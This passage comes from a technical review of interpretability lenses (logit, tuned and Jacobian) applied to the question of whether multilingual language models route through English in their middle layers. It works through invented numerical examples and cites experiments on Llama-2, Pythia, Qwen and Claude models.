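That expectation is reasonable but needs measuring, and *Learning to Read Out* does not directly measure how a row's length depends on frequency. It does treat length as a possible confound. When it compares the scores of two candidate answers with its feature analysis, it keeps only pairs in which the longer row is at most about 1.65 times as long as the shorter.

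Wendler and colleagues report that the rows of Llama-2 70B's unembedding matrix have an average length of 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23. These figures cover the whole vocabulary and are not broken down by language. For a normalised state of length 90 and a cosine of 0.1, a row of average length gives a logit of 13.7. A row one standard deviation longer, at the same angle, gives 15.8, which makes its token about eight times as probable.

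He and colleagues also show directly that decoding the same hidden state with different matrices can give different answers. They gave Pythia-1B, after 1,000 training steps, the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" and decoded the last hidden state. The wrong verb, "is", scored higher than "are" when they used the model's matrix from that point in training, but "are" scored higher when they used the matrix from the end of training. Over a set of such prompts, using the final matrix raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925.

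Much of this gain disappeared when they first rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible. Accuracy fell to 0.566, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The improvement therefore depended on how the final matrix was oriented relative to the early states, and doesn't by itself prove that the final matrix decodes them better. Even after rotation, however, the matrix from step 1,000 predicted the next token from step-256 states better than the step-256 matrix did, on Wikipedia text in nine languages. These experiments compare moments in training at the last layer, not layers within a finished model, and the mismatch is largest early in training. They still show that a logit reading depends on both the state and the matrix.

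### Do early layers default to common words?

A layer that has seen little context may fall back on common tokens, which would be English in a model trained mostly on English. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) supports the first part of this explanation, but only with a fitted lens. The study gave four models, including Llama-2 7B, passages from English Wikipedia cut off at a random point, and recorded the top-ranked next token at every layer. Under the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B came from the ten most frequent tokens in the vocabulary, compared with 33% at the output.

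With the plain logit lens the pattern reversed, and most of the early top predictions were tokens outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues think this is likely because there are tens of thousands of such tokens, so a lens that can't decode a state will usually produce one of them. They also compared the average probability of each token at each layer with its average at the output. In the early layers, the logit lens gave common tokens much lower probabilities than the output did, while the tuned lens roughly matched the output.

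A fitted lens might have learned to guess common words, so Gupta and colleagues retrained theirs while cutting the influence of the token "the" by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. They conclude that the preference for common tokens reflects what the early states contain.

For the pivot studies, which mostly use the plain lens, this rules out the simplest frequency explanation, that early states default to common English words. The readings from the first 40 layers of Llama-2 70B are nearly uniform, but they could still mildly favour one large group of tokens. Their entropy is about 14 bits, the same as for probability spread evenly over 16,384 tokens, about half the vocabulary. Any effect of frequency on the middle layers has to come through the unembedding rows, and only once the state contains something that the rows can match.

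### Drift between layers

The unembedding matrix fits the last layer's states, and earlier states can differ from these in ways unrelated to language. For example, a few of the *d* numbers in a hidden state, called outlier or rogue dimensions, can vary far more than the rest. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two of them.

Suppose a hidden state has four numbers, (10, 1, 1, 1), the first of which is an outlier. Llama-2's normalisation divides by the root mean square, here 5.07, which gives about (1.97, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20). The first number then supplies most of the score. If it is large on every input, tokens whose unembedding rows have a high value in that position always get a bonus, while the other three numbers, which may carry the content, shrink to a fifth of their size. Later layers may cancel the outlier before the output, but the lens is applied before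 those layers.

The rest of the state changes with depth as well. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each layer, a table showing how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together over many tokens. They compared the tables $A$ and $B$ of two layers with a cosine:

$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F \lVert B\rVert_F}$$

The similarity between two layers' covariance matrices is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their magnitudes. With the two outlier dimensions removed, this similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew, and the covariance often changed sharply at the last layer. The unembedding matrix is trained to decode the pattern that follows this final change.

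Larger drift predicts worse decoding. The tuned lens fits a separate map for each layer, and Belrose and colleagues tested each map on all the other layers. Using one layer's map on another raised the loss more when the two layers' covariances were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the rise in loss. This result is for fitted maps, but the logit lens in effect applies the last layer's map, which is the identity, to every earlier layer.

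Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the lens often ranked the token the model had just read first. This can happen because the running sum starts with the input token's vector, which stays in the sum until some layer cancels it. If that vector points in roughly the same direction as the token's output row, the lens will return that token.

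An echo like this biases the reading towards the language of the prompt. On Arabic text, the lens would return Arabic regardless of how the model processes it. The echo may therefore contribute to the finding that BLOOM's early and middle layers don't favour English while Qwen's do. However, Belrose and colleagues illustrate the echo on a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters, while the comparison with Qwen uses one with 7.1 billion.

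### Words in pieces and scripts in common

A language can also score lower because its words aren't single tokens. "Flower" has its own row in Llama-2's unembedding matrix, and training pulls that row towards hidden states about flowers. A word that the tokeniser splits into pieces has no row of its own. Its first piece also begins other words, so training pulls that piece's row towards states about many unrelated subjects, and the row can't line up closely with any one of them.

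The extreme case is a Chinese character with no token of its own, which the tokeniser splits into the three bytes that encode it. The main block of about 21,000 Chinese characters has only six possible first bytes, so a high score for the first byte of "flower" is equally a high score for thousands of other characters. Wendler and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing Chinese words that are single tokens, but they add up the probabilities of all possible first tokens, which can still favour English. An English word has many possible beginnings, while a Chinese character has only its own token and its first byte. If English has six such tokens and Chinese two, a uniform lens would give English three times the Chinese score, though both would be under 0.02%. In the middle layers, where probabilities are large, the effect depends on how much probability the lens gives to short pieces such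 as "f". The stricter rule that Zhong and colleagues use avoids this, but it lowers the score of any word that takes several tokens. That can also favour English, whose words are more often single tokens.

Languages that share a script create the opposite problem, because one token can count for more than one of them. English, French and Dutch share the Latin alphabet, and Chinese and Japanese share Chinese characters. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, ran into this while testing models that write out their reasoning in Japanese. A Japanese text is easy to recognise because it nearly always contains hiragana, which Chinese doesn't use, but a single token in Chinese characters could belong to either language. Jinnai therefore reported only whether the lens readings favoured English or non-English tokens.

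When Jinnai inspected the decoded tokens by hand, they seemed to be mostly Japanese from the early layers on in the model trained to reason in Japanese. The two models it descends from showed many Chinese tokens. Counting all tokens in Chinese characters as Japanese would have found far more Japanese in those two models than the hand inspection did.

### English words from a state without English

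Even with single tokens, different spellings and no drift, the lens can return an English word from a state that contains no English. The following numbers are invented. Let the vector $c$ stand for the concept of a flower, independently of any language, and let its squared length be 10. Suppose the hidden state after some middle layer is exactly $c$. The English row for "flower" is $1.2c$. The French row for "fleur" is $c + u$, where $u$ is a French component at right angles to $c$. The two logits are

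$$c \cdot 1.2c = 12 \qquad\qquad c \cdot (c + u) = 10 + 0 = 10$$

Softmax turns a logit difference of 2 into a probability ratio of about 7.4, so the English word gets 88% of the probability that the two words share. In this example, neither the state nor the English row has an English component. Adding one to the row would make no difference, because the state has no matching component.

Now suppose that the later layers add the French component step by step, and let the squared length of $u$ be 4.4.

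| Hidden state | Score of "flower" | Score of "fleur" | English share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 12 | 10 | 88% |
| $c + 0.5u$ | 12 | 12.2 | 45% |
| $c + u$ | 12 | 14.4 | 8% |

This is the pattern from the pivot studies, with English first and the target language later, but here the state never contains anything English. With $u$ of this size, both rows have a squared length of 14.4, so rescaling all rows to the same length would not remove the English advantage. The advantage arises because the English row points entirely along the concept direction, while part of the French row's length comes from a component specific to French.

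Normalisation can exaggerate or reduce the effect. If the lens doubles the length of the state, the scores rise from 12 and 10 to 24 and 20, and the English share rises to 98%. If it halves the length, the share falls to 73%. A plot of probabilities over layers would therefore show a much larger lead for English in the first case than in the second.

The example adds numbers to the sketch that Wendler and colleagues use to explain the English lead. They present the sketch as a simplification that fits their curves, and they don't measure the concept component of English and Chinese rows separately.

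*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) may offer a way to do this. It breaks each row of the matrix into a small number of features that many rows share, then splits any difference between two logits into a contribution from each feature. A feature that two rows share equally adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels. In the invented example, the method would trace the whole difference of 2 to the concept feature. If the state really leaned towards English, a feature common to English words should contribute to the difference. On real models the split is approximate. Over 8,009 logit differences in six models, the typical error was about 10% of the difference, but for roughly a fifth to a quarter of them the reconstruction got the sign wrong or was off by half or more.

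### What controlled word lists remove

The pivot studies deal with several of these problems. Wendler and colleagues' word filter removes most shared spellings, and their Chinese list removes the difference between whole words and pieces. They also translated each word together with its cloze sentence, so that a word with two meanings would get the right translation, and discarded items where the translated sentence didn't contain the expected word.

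An echo of the input can't produce their results either, because they read the state at the opening quotation mark before the missing word, where an echo would return a quotation mark.

Their design also shows that a blanket preference for English can't be the whole explanation. When the prompt asks for the translation of "fleur", a lens that raised all English tokens equally would raise "mountain" as much as "flower". But the lens singles out the correct English word in the middle layers, so the state must contain information about flowers. A blanket preference can still make the lens favour "flower" over its translation. If the lens added 2 to every English logit, a tie between the two words would become 88% to 12% in favour of English.

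One could remove a fixed bonus of this kind by taking the score of "flower" on the flower prompt and subtracting its average score on all the other prompts, then doing the same for the Chinese word. The bonus would cancel because it is the same on every prompt.

The control would not change the 12-against-10 example. If the concepts in the other prompts are at right angles to $c$, both words average zero on those prompts, so subtracting the averages still leaves 12 against 10. The English row responds more strongly to the concept. Because this advantage appears only when the right concept is present, no choice of words removes it.

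### The comparison between language mixes

The best reply to the charge that the logit lens is biased towards English is that it gives different results on different models. English almost disappeared from the middle layers of LLM-jp, whose training data is half Japanese, on some tasks, and Schut and colleagues found that the share of words passing through English varies widely between models. A bias that is the same for all models can't explain either result.

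Jinnai compares three models from one family: Qwen-3-8B; a Swallow model, which is Qwen-3-8B trained further on Japanese text; and CAT-Thinking, which is that Swallow model trained again to reason in Japanese. Jinnai applied the logit lens at the first token of the reasoning, on 30 to 50 questions from each of four test sets. On English science questions, Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens at an earlier layer than the two models with additional Japanese training. Those two had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted towards English tokens and CAT-Thinking shifted away from them. Jinnai treats the lens as suggestive rather than causal evidence, and one opening token per question is a narrow sample of a model's reasoning. Still, all three models went through the same procedure, so the procedure alone can't explain the difference.

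These comparisons rule out a uniform bias, but not one that training builds into the unembedding matrix. A model trained on as much Japanese as English will have different rows as well as different states. In the invented example, its Japanese row for "flower" might be $1.2c$ and its English row $c$ plus an English component. The same neutral state $c$ would then decode as Japanese. The reading would look like a change of working language, although only the unembedding matrix had changed.

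The matrix swaps in *Learning to Read Out* suggest a way to separate the effect of the decoding matrix from that of the hidden states. One could keep Llama-2's hidden states fixed, decode them with the matrix from Swallow, a model derived from Llama-2, and see how much of the shift towards Japanese still appears. However, the fall from 0.925 to 0.566 after rotation suggests that the result may depend heavily on how one aligns the two models' vector spaces.

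Variation within a single model is stronger evidence about the hidden states, because the unembedding matrix stays the same. In LLM-jp, the stronger language in the middle layers was Japanese when the output was Chinese, and English when the output was French. The matrix can't cause that change by itself, so something in the states must depend on the output language. This doesn't mean the states contain Japanese. A component that marks the coming answer as Chinese might also raise the scores of Japanese tokens, since the two languages share much of their script. Choosing words written with different characters in the two languages prevents a direct match between tokens, but their rows in the matrix could still be similar.

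## The tuned lens: what it corrects and what it hides

The tuned lens adds a correction to the logit lens, fitted separately for each layer. This reduces the marginal bias and the effects of drift between layers, but the fitting favours readings that resemble the model's final output. When a prompt has a Chinese answer and a middle layer decodes as English, the English reading counts as an error in the fitting. The tuned lens may therefore remove the detour through English that the pivot studies look for.

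### Two corrections

The logit lens sets everything the later layers would add to zero. Belrose and colleagues first replace that zero with a constant vector $b_l$, which is the same at every position and which the fitting chooses:

$$\text{softmax}\left(U \cdot \text{norm}(h^{(l)} + b_l)\right)$$

If the later layers lower a token's score by 3 on average, this offset can lower it by 3 as well.

An offset doesn't help when a middle layer stores information in different directions from the last layer. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers. At layer 20 the first number records how strongly the context calls for "flower", but the last layer records this in the second number, so the unembedding row for "flower" is (0, 1). The state (5, 0) then scores zero for "flower". An offset would raise the score on every prompt, including those unrelated to flowers. A matrix that swaps the two numbers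 turns the state into (0, 5), which scores 5.

The second correction is therefore a matrix $A_l$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Together the two give the tuned lens:

$$p^{(l)}_{\text{tuned}} = \text{softmax}\left(U \cdot \text{norm}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)\right)$$

A matrix followed by an offset is an affine map. Leaving normalisation aside, the score of token $v$ with row $w_v$ splits into two parts:

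$$w_v \cdot (A_l h^{(l)} + b_l) = (A_l^\top w_v) \cdot h^{(l)} + w_v \cdot b_l$$

At each layer, the tuned lens gives every token a new unembedding row, $A_l^\top w_v$, and an offset that doesn't depend on the input.

Researchers choose $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final distribution $p^{(L)}$, averaged over a large body of text, while the model's own weights stay fixed:

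$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\left(p^{(L)} \,\|\, p^{(l)}_{\text{tuned}}\right)\right]$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's prediction, not the token that actually comes next. If the model gives "tree" 70% where the text has "flower", the lens minimizes its loss by also giving "tree" 70%. A probe trained on the true next token could learn regularities of language that the model never learned, in which case its accuracy would tell us little about the model. Learning such regularities doesn't help the tuned lens, because its loss is already zero when it reproduces the model's prediction. But the map for layer 20 can still lower its loss by producing an answer that the model itself reaches only at layer 60.

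The tuned lens has fewer parameters than a probe with its own unembedding matrix. For Llama-2 7B, $A_l$ has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 17 million per layer and 540 million over all 32 layers. A new unembedding matrix would have 131 million per layer. Belrose and colleagues found that fitting such a matrix also took considerably more training and often gave worse predictions. They train the tuned lens for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, which takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

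### How well the fitted readings predict

Belrose and colleagues compared the lenses by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. A perplexity of 50 means an even choice among 50 tokens. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Pythia and BLOOM families, on text it had not been fitted on. It also had much smaller marginal bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B. For BLOOM 560M, the advantage held whether or not the lens kept the model's last layer.

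Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found the same advantage at every layer of Mamba and RWKV, two families of non-transformer language models. Mamba uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them, and in its earliest layers even the tuned lens returns the input token. Fitting the lens therefore doesn't always stop it from repeating the input, so an early reading in the language of the prompt may just be the input token.

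Low perplexity shows that the fitting worked, since the loss rewards agreement with the model's output. A measure outside the loss gives stronger evidence. Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on a set of multiple-choice tests and recorded how many layers it took for the lens's top answer to each question to stop changing. They compared this with the point in training after which the model's own answer stopped changing. Questions that the model learned late also tended to settle in late layers. The tuned lens showed this link more strongly than the logit lens in 8 of 11 tests. In a test of whether two questions mean the same, the rank correlation was 0.585 for the tuned lens and −0.340 for the logit lens.

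In the early layers, however, the tuned lens's better predictions may not come from the hidden state at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, which leaves a state unchanged. When they removed the offset, the tuned and logit lenses gave almost the same readings. The offset is the same for every input, so in these layers the tuned lens was in effect predicting from average word frequencies.

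This complicates Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the common words in early tuned-lens readings reflect the states. If the offset also dominates in the models they studied, the common words come from the lens. Decoding the same states without the offset would show where the words come from.

### Using one layer's map on another

A map fitted for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss. Transfer is worse from a layer with outlier dimensions to one without them than in the opposite direction. Belrose and colleagues also removed the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, and only removing the first seriously damaged the model's predictions. This may explain why neighbouring layers are so compatible.

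Maps fitted on a model also carry over to fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna 13B is a chat model built from LLaMA 13B, the predecessor of Llama-2. Belrose and colleagues combined maps fitted on LLaMA with Vicuna's unembedding matrix and compared the result with a lens fitted on Vicuna directly. On text like LLaMA's training data, the transferred lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than the directly fitted lens. On chat conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

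This suggests a control for comparing models such as Llama-2 and Swallow, the version trained further on Japanese. Using the same maps for both models would rule out differences in fitting as an explanation for differences in the lens's output. But Swallow's additional training may have changed its hidden states much more than chat training changed Vicuna's.

### Causal basis extraction

A probe can predict the output from features that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues devised causal basis extraction, which finds the directions in a hidden state that most influence the lens's prediction and then tests whether they also influence the model's output.

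The influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$, such as the tuned lens, is the average change in its output when one erases that direction:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{KL}\left(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h, v))\right)\right]$$

$r(h, v)$ is the state $h$ with its component along $v$ replaced by that component's average in the data. Setting the component to zero would be misleading, because a component that is large on every input may work as a constant. A search finds the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers then erase each direction from the model's own hidden states at that layer, run the remaining layers and measure how much the final output changes.

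At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens. Erasing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

These figures compare how much the two outputs move, but the outputs could move in different ways. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran a second test on Pythia 160M, in which they replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with those from another input and measured whether the lens's prediction and the model's prediction shifted towards the same tokens. Agreement increased with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

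Causal basis extraction is slow because it searches for directions one at a time, and each layer has as many directions as the state has dimensions. Erasure can also leave traces of the information behind or damage other information, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Even if the output doesn't change after erasure, the model may still use the information, since a copy may exist elsewhere.

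The main limit for claims about language is that the search starts from the lens. If the fitted matrix sends an English component to zero, erasing that component doesn't change the lens's output, so the search ranks it last however much the model uses it. The correlation of 0.89 suggests that the lens left out little that mattered on average in the test text, but that text came from a mostly English collection. An English step on the way to a Chinese word would affect very few positions in such text, so it would barely change the average.

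### Why the fitting may erase a detour

Wendler and colleagues considered the tuned lens for their study and rejected it. They argued that fitting a map from internal states to the final, non-English prediction would "optimize away" the English signal they were looking for. The argument has four premises:

1. On a non-English prompt, a middle-layer state may contain an English component and, alongside it, information about which language the answer needs.
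2. The fitting text contains enough positions of this kind for the map to learn from them.
3. The loss falls when the reading matches the model's final output, which on these prompts is not English.
4. An affine map can use the information about the answer's language to raise the right words and suppress the English ones.

If all four hold, the tuned lens will show the output language in the middle layers even if the model passes through English.

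An invented example illustrates the fourth premise. As before, $c$ is the concept of a flower, with squared length 10, and $u$ is a French component with squared length 4.4. This time the example adds a real English component $e$, with squared length 3, and a marker $m$ that makes the later layers answer in French. All four are at right angles to one another. The row for "flower" is $1.2c + e$, and the row for "fleur" is $c + u$. The middle-layer state is $c + e + m$. The later layers respond to the marker by removing $e$ and adding $u$.

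| Reading | Vector that the unembedding matrix decodes | "flower" | "fleur" | English share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, middle layer | $c + e + m$ | 15 | 10 | 99% |
| Fitted lens, middle layer | $c + u$ | 12 | 14.4 | 8% |
| Model's final output | $c + u + m$ | 12 | 14.4 | 8% |

The fitted matrix in this example keeps $c$, sends $m$ to $u$ and sends $e$ to zero. Its loss on this prompt is zero, while the plain logit lens is 6.2 bits away from the final output. It can also handle English prompts correctly if it sends the marker for an English answer to $e$. The tuned lens has the lower loss, but it shows French from the start even though the model passes through English by construction.

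### Evidence that the tuned lens skips steps

Gurnee and colleagues directly tested whether lenses reveal steps that a model takes but doesn't write down. For example, when a model names the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, "Tchaikovsky" is an unwritten step on the way to "Russian". An English "flower" between "fleur" and its Chinese translation would be the same kind of step.

Gurnee and colleagues used six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, one of them multilingual, and recorded how highly each lens ranked the concept. The tuned lens did worse than both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a fitted lens based on average causal effects. It recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry sets. They conclude that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. The survey by Barez and colleagues repeats this conclusion but bases it on the same experiments,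 so it adds no independent support.

The tuned lens's two worst results don't carry over directly to the pivot studies. In those two sets, the next token at the reading position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens fitted to predict the next token would naturally return punctuation. Wendler and colleagues read the state just before the answer word, where the next token is informative. The tuned lens also trailed on the other sets, and that result does bear on their case. The team that proposed the Jacobian lens reported it, using a model whose weights are not public.

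Gurnee and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which rewards correlation with the output rather than a causal effect on it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical study still in progress, finds that if hidden states were Gaussian, the affine map with the smallest squared error would match the model's average causal effect. Real hidden states have outlier dimensions, and the tuned lens minimises a divergence between probabilities instead of a squared error, so its map can differ from that average effect.

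Evidence also suggests that the fitting doesn't always erase what differs from the final answer. Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts in which the worked examples had wrong answers. For BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy fell to chance at the last layer, but the tuned lens gave more accurate answers at earlier layers, with accuracy peaking about 40% to 45% of the way through the network.

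One likely reason is that ordinary text contains few deliberately wrong examples, so the map could learn little about how the later layers respond to them. The same could be true of French-to-Chinese translation if the lens was fitted on mostly English text. In that case the second premise fails, and a real English phase might survive. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the text used to fit the lens.

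### Can an affine map add information?

Defenders of the tuned lens can reply that the map's only input is the hidden state. If the lens produces French tokens at a middle layer, they can argue, the state must already contain what is needed to produce French, and the lens only makes it visible.

The reply is right about the matrix, since the French reading in the example depends on the marker $m$, which is in the state. But the state also contains $e$, which the matrix discards. The reading "fleur" correctly shows that the answer is available at that layer, but it is misleading about what else is there. The matrix also changes what $m$ represents. In the state, $m$ is an instruction to later layers to answer in French, and it becomes a French component only in the fitted reading.

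The reply does not hold for the tuned lens's offset, which depends on the fitting text and not on the current state. The offset can therefore add a word to a reading when nothing in the state supports it. This appears to happen in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5.

Affine maps have a limit that helps the defenders. They act separately on the concept $c$ and the marker $m$ in a state, because $A(c + m) = Ac + Am$. A map can therefore add a general French component whenever the marker is present, which is enough to erase the detour if French words differ from English ones mainly by such a shared component. But if each concept needs its own French adjustment, applied only when the marker is present, no single affine map can supply it, and some of the English reading would remain.

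### Reading the two lenses together

When the logit lens gives noise and the tuned lens gives words, the difference may come from drift that the fitting has corrected. The words may also come from the tuned lens's learned offset, which one can check by comparing them with the words the offset produces by itself. A reading that stays the same when the prompt changes gives no information about the hidden state.

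If both lenses decode words in the output language at every layer, those words show no sign of a pivot language. This is weaker evidence against a pivot when the prompt and the answer share a language, because an echo of the input could produce the same result. It also does not rule out an English component that is too faint for the logit lens to show and that the tuned lens's fitted map removes.

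If both lenses decode English words from the middle layers, that is stronger evidence than the logit lens can give alone, provided that the tuned lens was fitted on plenty of text in the output language, because the fitting loss then pushes against English readings. If the fitting text was mostly English, the agreement is much weaker evidence, since the tuned lens's learned matrix and offset may themselves favour English. Even with enough text in the output language, the agreement doesn't show whether the hidden state contains English or is only closer to English words. Both lenses score tokens with the same unembedding matrix, and fitting may not remove the advantage of its English rows.

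The results are hardest to interpret when the logit lens gives English and the tuned lens gives the output language. This shows that, by that layer, an affine map can extract the answer in the output language from the state. It doesn't show that the model avoids English, because the tuned lens may have corrected a false English reading or erased a true one. Fitting only the offset, without the matrix, would help distinguish these explanations. An offset can't respond to a marker that is present only on some prompts, so if it is enough to remove the English lead on text that mixes several languages, a fixed bonus for English words is the likelier cause. If the lead disappears only when the matrix is added, both explanations remain possible, and separating them requires removing the English component from the model's own state and checking whether the answer changes.

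## The Jacobian lens and the effect of the text a lens is fitted on

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, so it can skip a step that the model takes. The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026, also applies a fitted matrix to the hidden state, but the matrix comes from measurements of cause and effect inside the model, averaged over a body of text. Changing the language of that text can change the language of the word the lens returns for the same hidden state.

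### How the lens turns an effect into a word

Adding a tiny amount to one of the $d$ numbers in the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$ shifts the final state at position $t$ and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it. A Jacobian matrix contains these proportions. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the shift in the $i$-th number of the final state per unit added to the $j$-th number of the earlier state.

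A Jacobian holds only for the prompt that produced it. If a prompt asks for the opposite of a word, pushing the state towards "small" may make the model say "big", while in most other prompts the same push makes "small" more likely. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency. They therefore averaged over starting positions, over all positions from there to the end of the sequence, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining data:

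$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \geq t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}}\right]$$

The lens multiplies a state by this matrix and then proceeds as the logit lens does:

$$p^{(l)}_{\text{Jacobian}} = \text{softmax}\left(U \cdot \text{norm}(J_l h^{(l)})\right)$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged, this is exactly the logit lens. The residual stream shows what the identity leaves out. With $r^{(j)}$ again standing for what layer $j$ adds, the Jacobian at the state's own position is

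$$\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_t}{\partial h^{(l)}_t} = I + \sum_{j=l+1}^{L} \frac{\partial r^{(j)}_t}{\partial h^{(l)}_t}$$

The logit lens keeps $I$ and drops every term that describes how later layers respond to the state.

The Jacobian lens has no offset, so unlike the tuned lens it can't return a default word regardless of the state. It also has a different aim, which is to rank words by how strongly the state disposes the model to say them, now or later, across many contexts. On ordinary text it was the worst of the three lenses at matching the model's next-token prediction, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues count this in its favour, because a concept that the model needs three sentences later counts as a wrong guess at the next token.

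Averaging favours some directions in the hidden state over others. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength with which the matrix passes on a direction $v$ is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J_l v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect that a push along $v$ has on later states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1, with $\rho_\tau$ measuring how similar the effect is at different later positions and $\rho_c$ measuring how similar it is in different contexts. A direction with a strong effect in every context can therefore vanish from the lens if the effects point in opposite directions. Ostrow and colleagues tested their predictions on small transformers and an artificial sequence task, so applying them to languages is an inference. A push that adds something English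 in English text and something Chinese in Chinese text would have a low $\rho_c$ in a mixed corpus and a high $\rho_c$ in a corpus of one language.

### Chinese prompts through the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' main multilingual example is a Chinese prompt that asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the antonym of 小 ("small"), which the model correctly gives as 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens returns the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and separately tracks the language it has to write in.

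They also tested whether the model uses what the lens detected. Each vocabulary token has a lens vector, the direction in the hidden state that raises that token's score. They measured how much of the hidden state lay along the vectors for "big" and "long", swapped the two amounts, did the same for "bigger" and "longer", and let the model continue. Its answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long").

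This is good evidence that the Chinese answer depends on something the English-labelled vectors pick up, but weaker evidence that this something is English. The lens vector for "big" points towards whatever makes the model likely to say "big", which includes the concept of bigness as well as anything specific to the English word. Swapping the concept of bigness for that of length would change the Chinese answer even in a model with no English step.

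Another of their readings shows that the language of a returned token can be misleading. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results in a safety test, the lens returned "fake", "injection" and "fraud", along with the Chinese character for "fake". The transcript was in English, and it would be odd to conclude that the model was assessing it in Chinese.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings whatever the task. They then swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. When asked to name the language, the model now answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence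 planted among the Spanish ones. The pattern held over eight passages. The model evidently uses the component that the lens labels "Spanish" to answer questions about the language, but relies on something else to write Spanish. A lens can therefore return a word that is really in the state but reveals little about how the model does the task at hand.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a multilingual prompt. The Jacobian and logit lenses gave much the same sequence of "opposite", then "big" or "large", then the Chinese answer, though the Jacobian lens returned "Chinese" one layer earlier. The tuned lens gave the Chinese answer from early layers onwards, and "big" appeared only at lower ranks. Wendler and colleagues had feared this loss of an English intermediate when they decided against the tuned lens.

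The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, where the tuned lens trailed. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four, including the multilingual set. A Jacobian lens averaged over only ten prompts already beat both other lenses. The score counts a concept as found if it ranks high at any layer, so it measures sensitivity but does not penalize misleading words that also rank high.

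The lens misses much of the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt hidden states from small combinations of lens vectors, and these never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. The lens also has only one vector per token, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black". Its success fell sharply as the hidden concept took more tokens, so it would work less well for languages whose words the tokeniser splits into many pieces.

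### One hidden state, "London" and 伦敦

Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens changed little when they varied the number of fitting texts and the choice of token positions. They don't describe varying the language of the text. *Sparse Readout Prism*, by He and colleagues, tests the effect of language in two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B.

For each model, they fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts, all from C4, a large collection of web pages. They then ran 80 prompts and used both lenses to decode the hidden state at the last position at four layers. The hidden states were the same for both lenses, so only the fitted matrix could make the results differ. One prompt said in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing and asked for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave its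 Chinese name, 伦敦.

A different top word could also arise by chance from which 100 texts went into the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect, so this risk is real. He and colleagues therefore fitted two lenses per language on Ministral, using separate sets of texts. The table gives their results in order of layer depth.

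| Lenses compared | Different top token, % of prompts | Same dominant feature, % of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B, layers 21, 24, 26, 29** | | |
| English and Chinese Jacobian | 80, 66, 51, 62 | 26, 70, 75, 70 |
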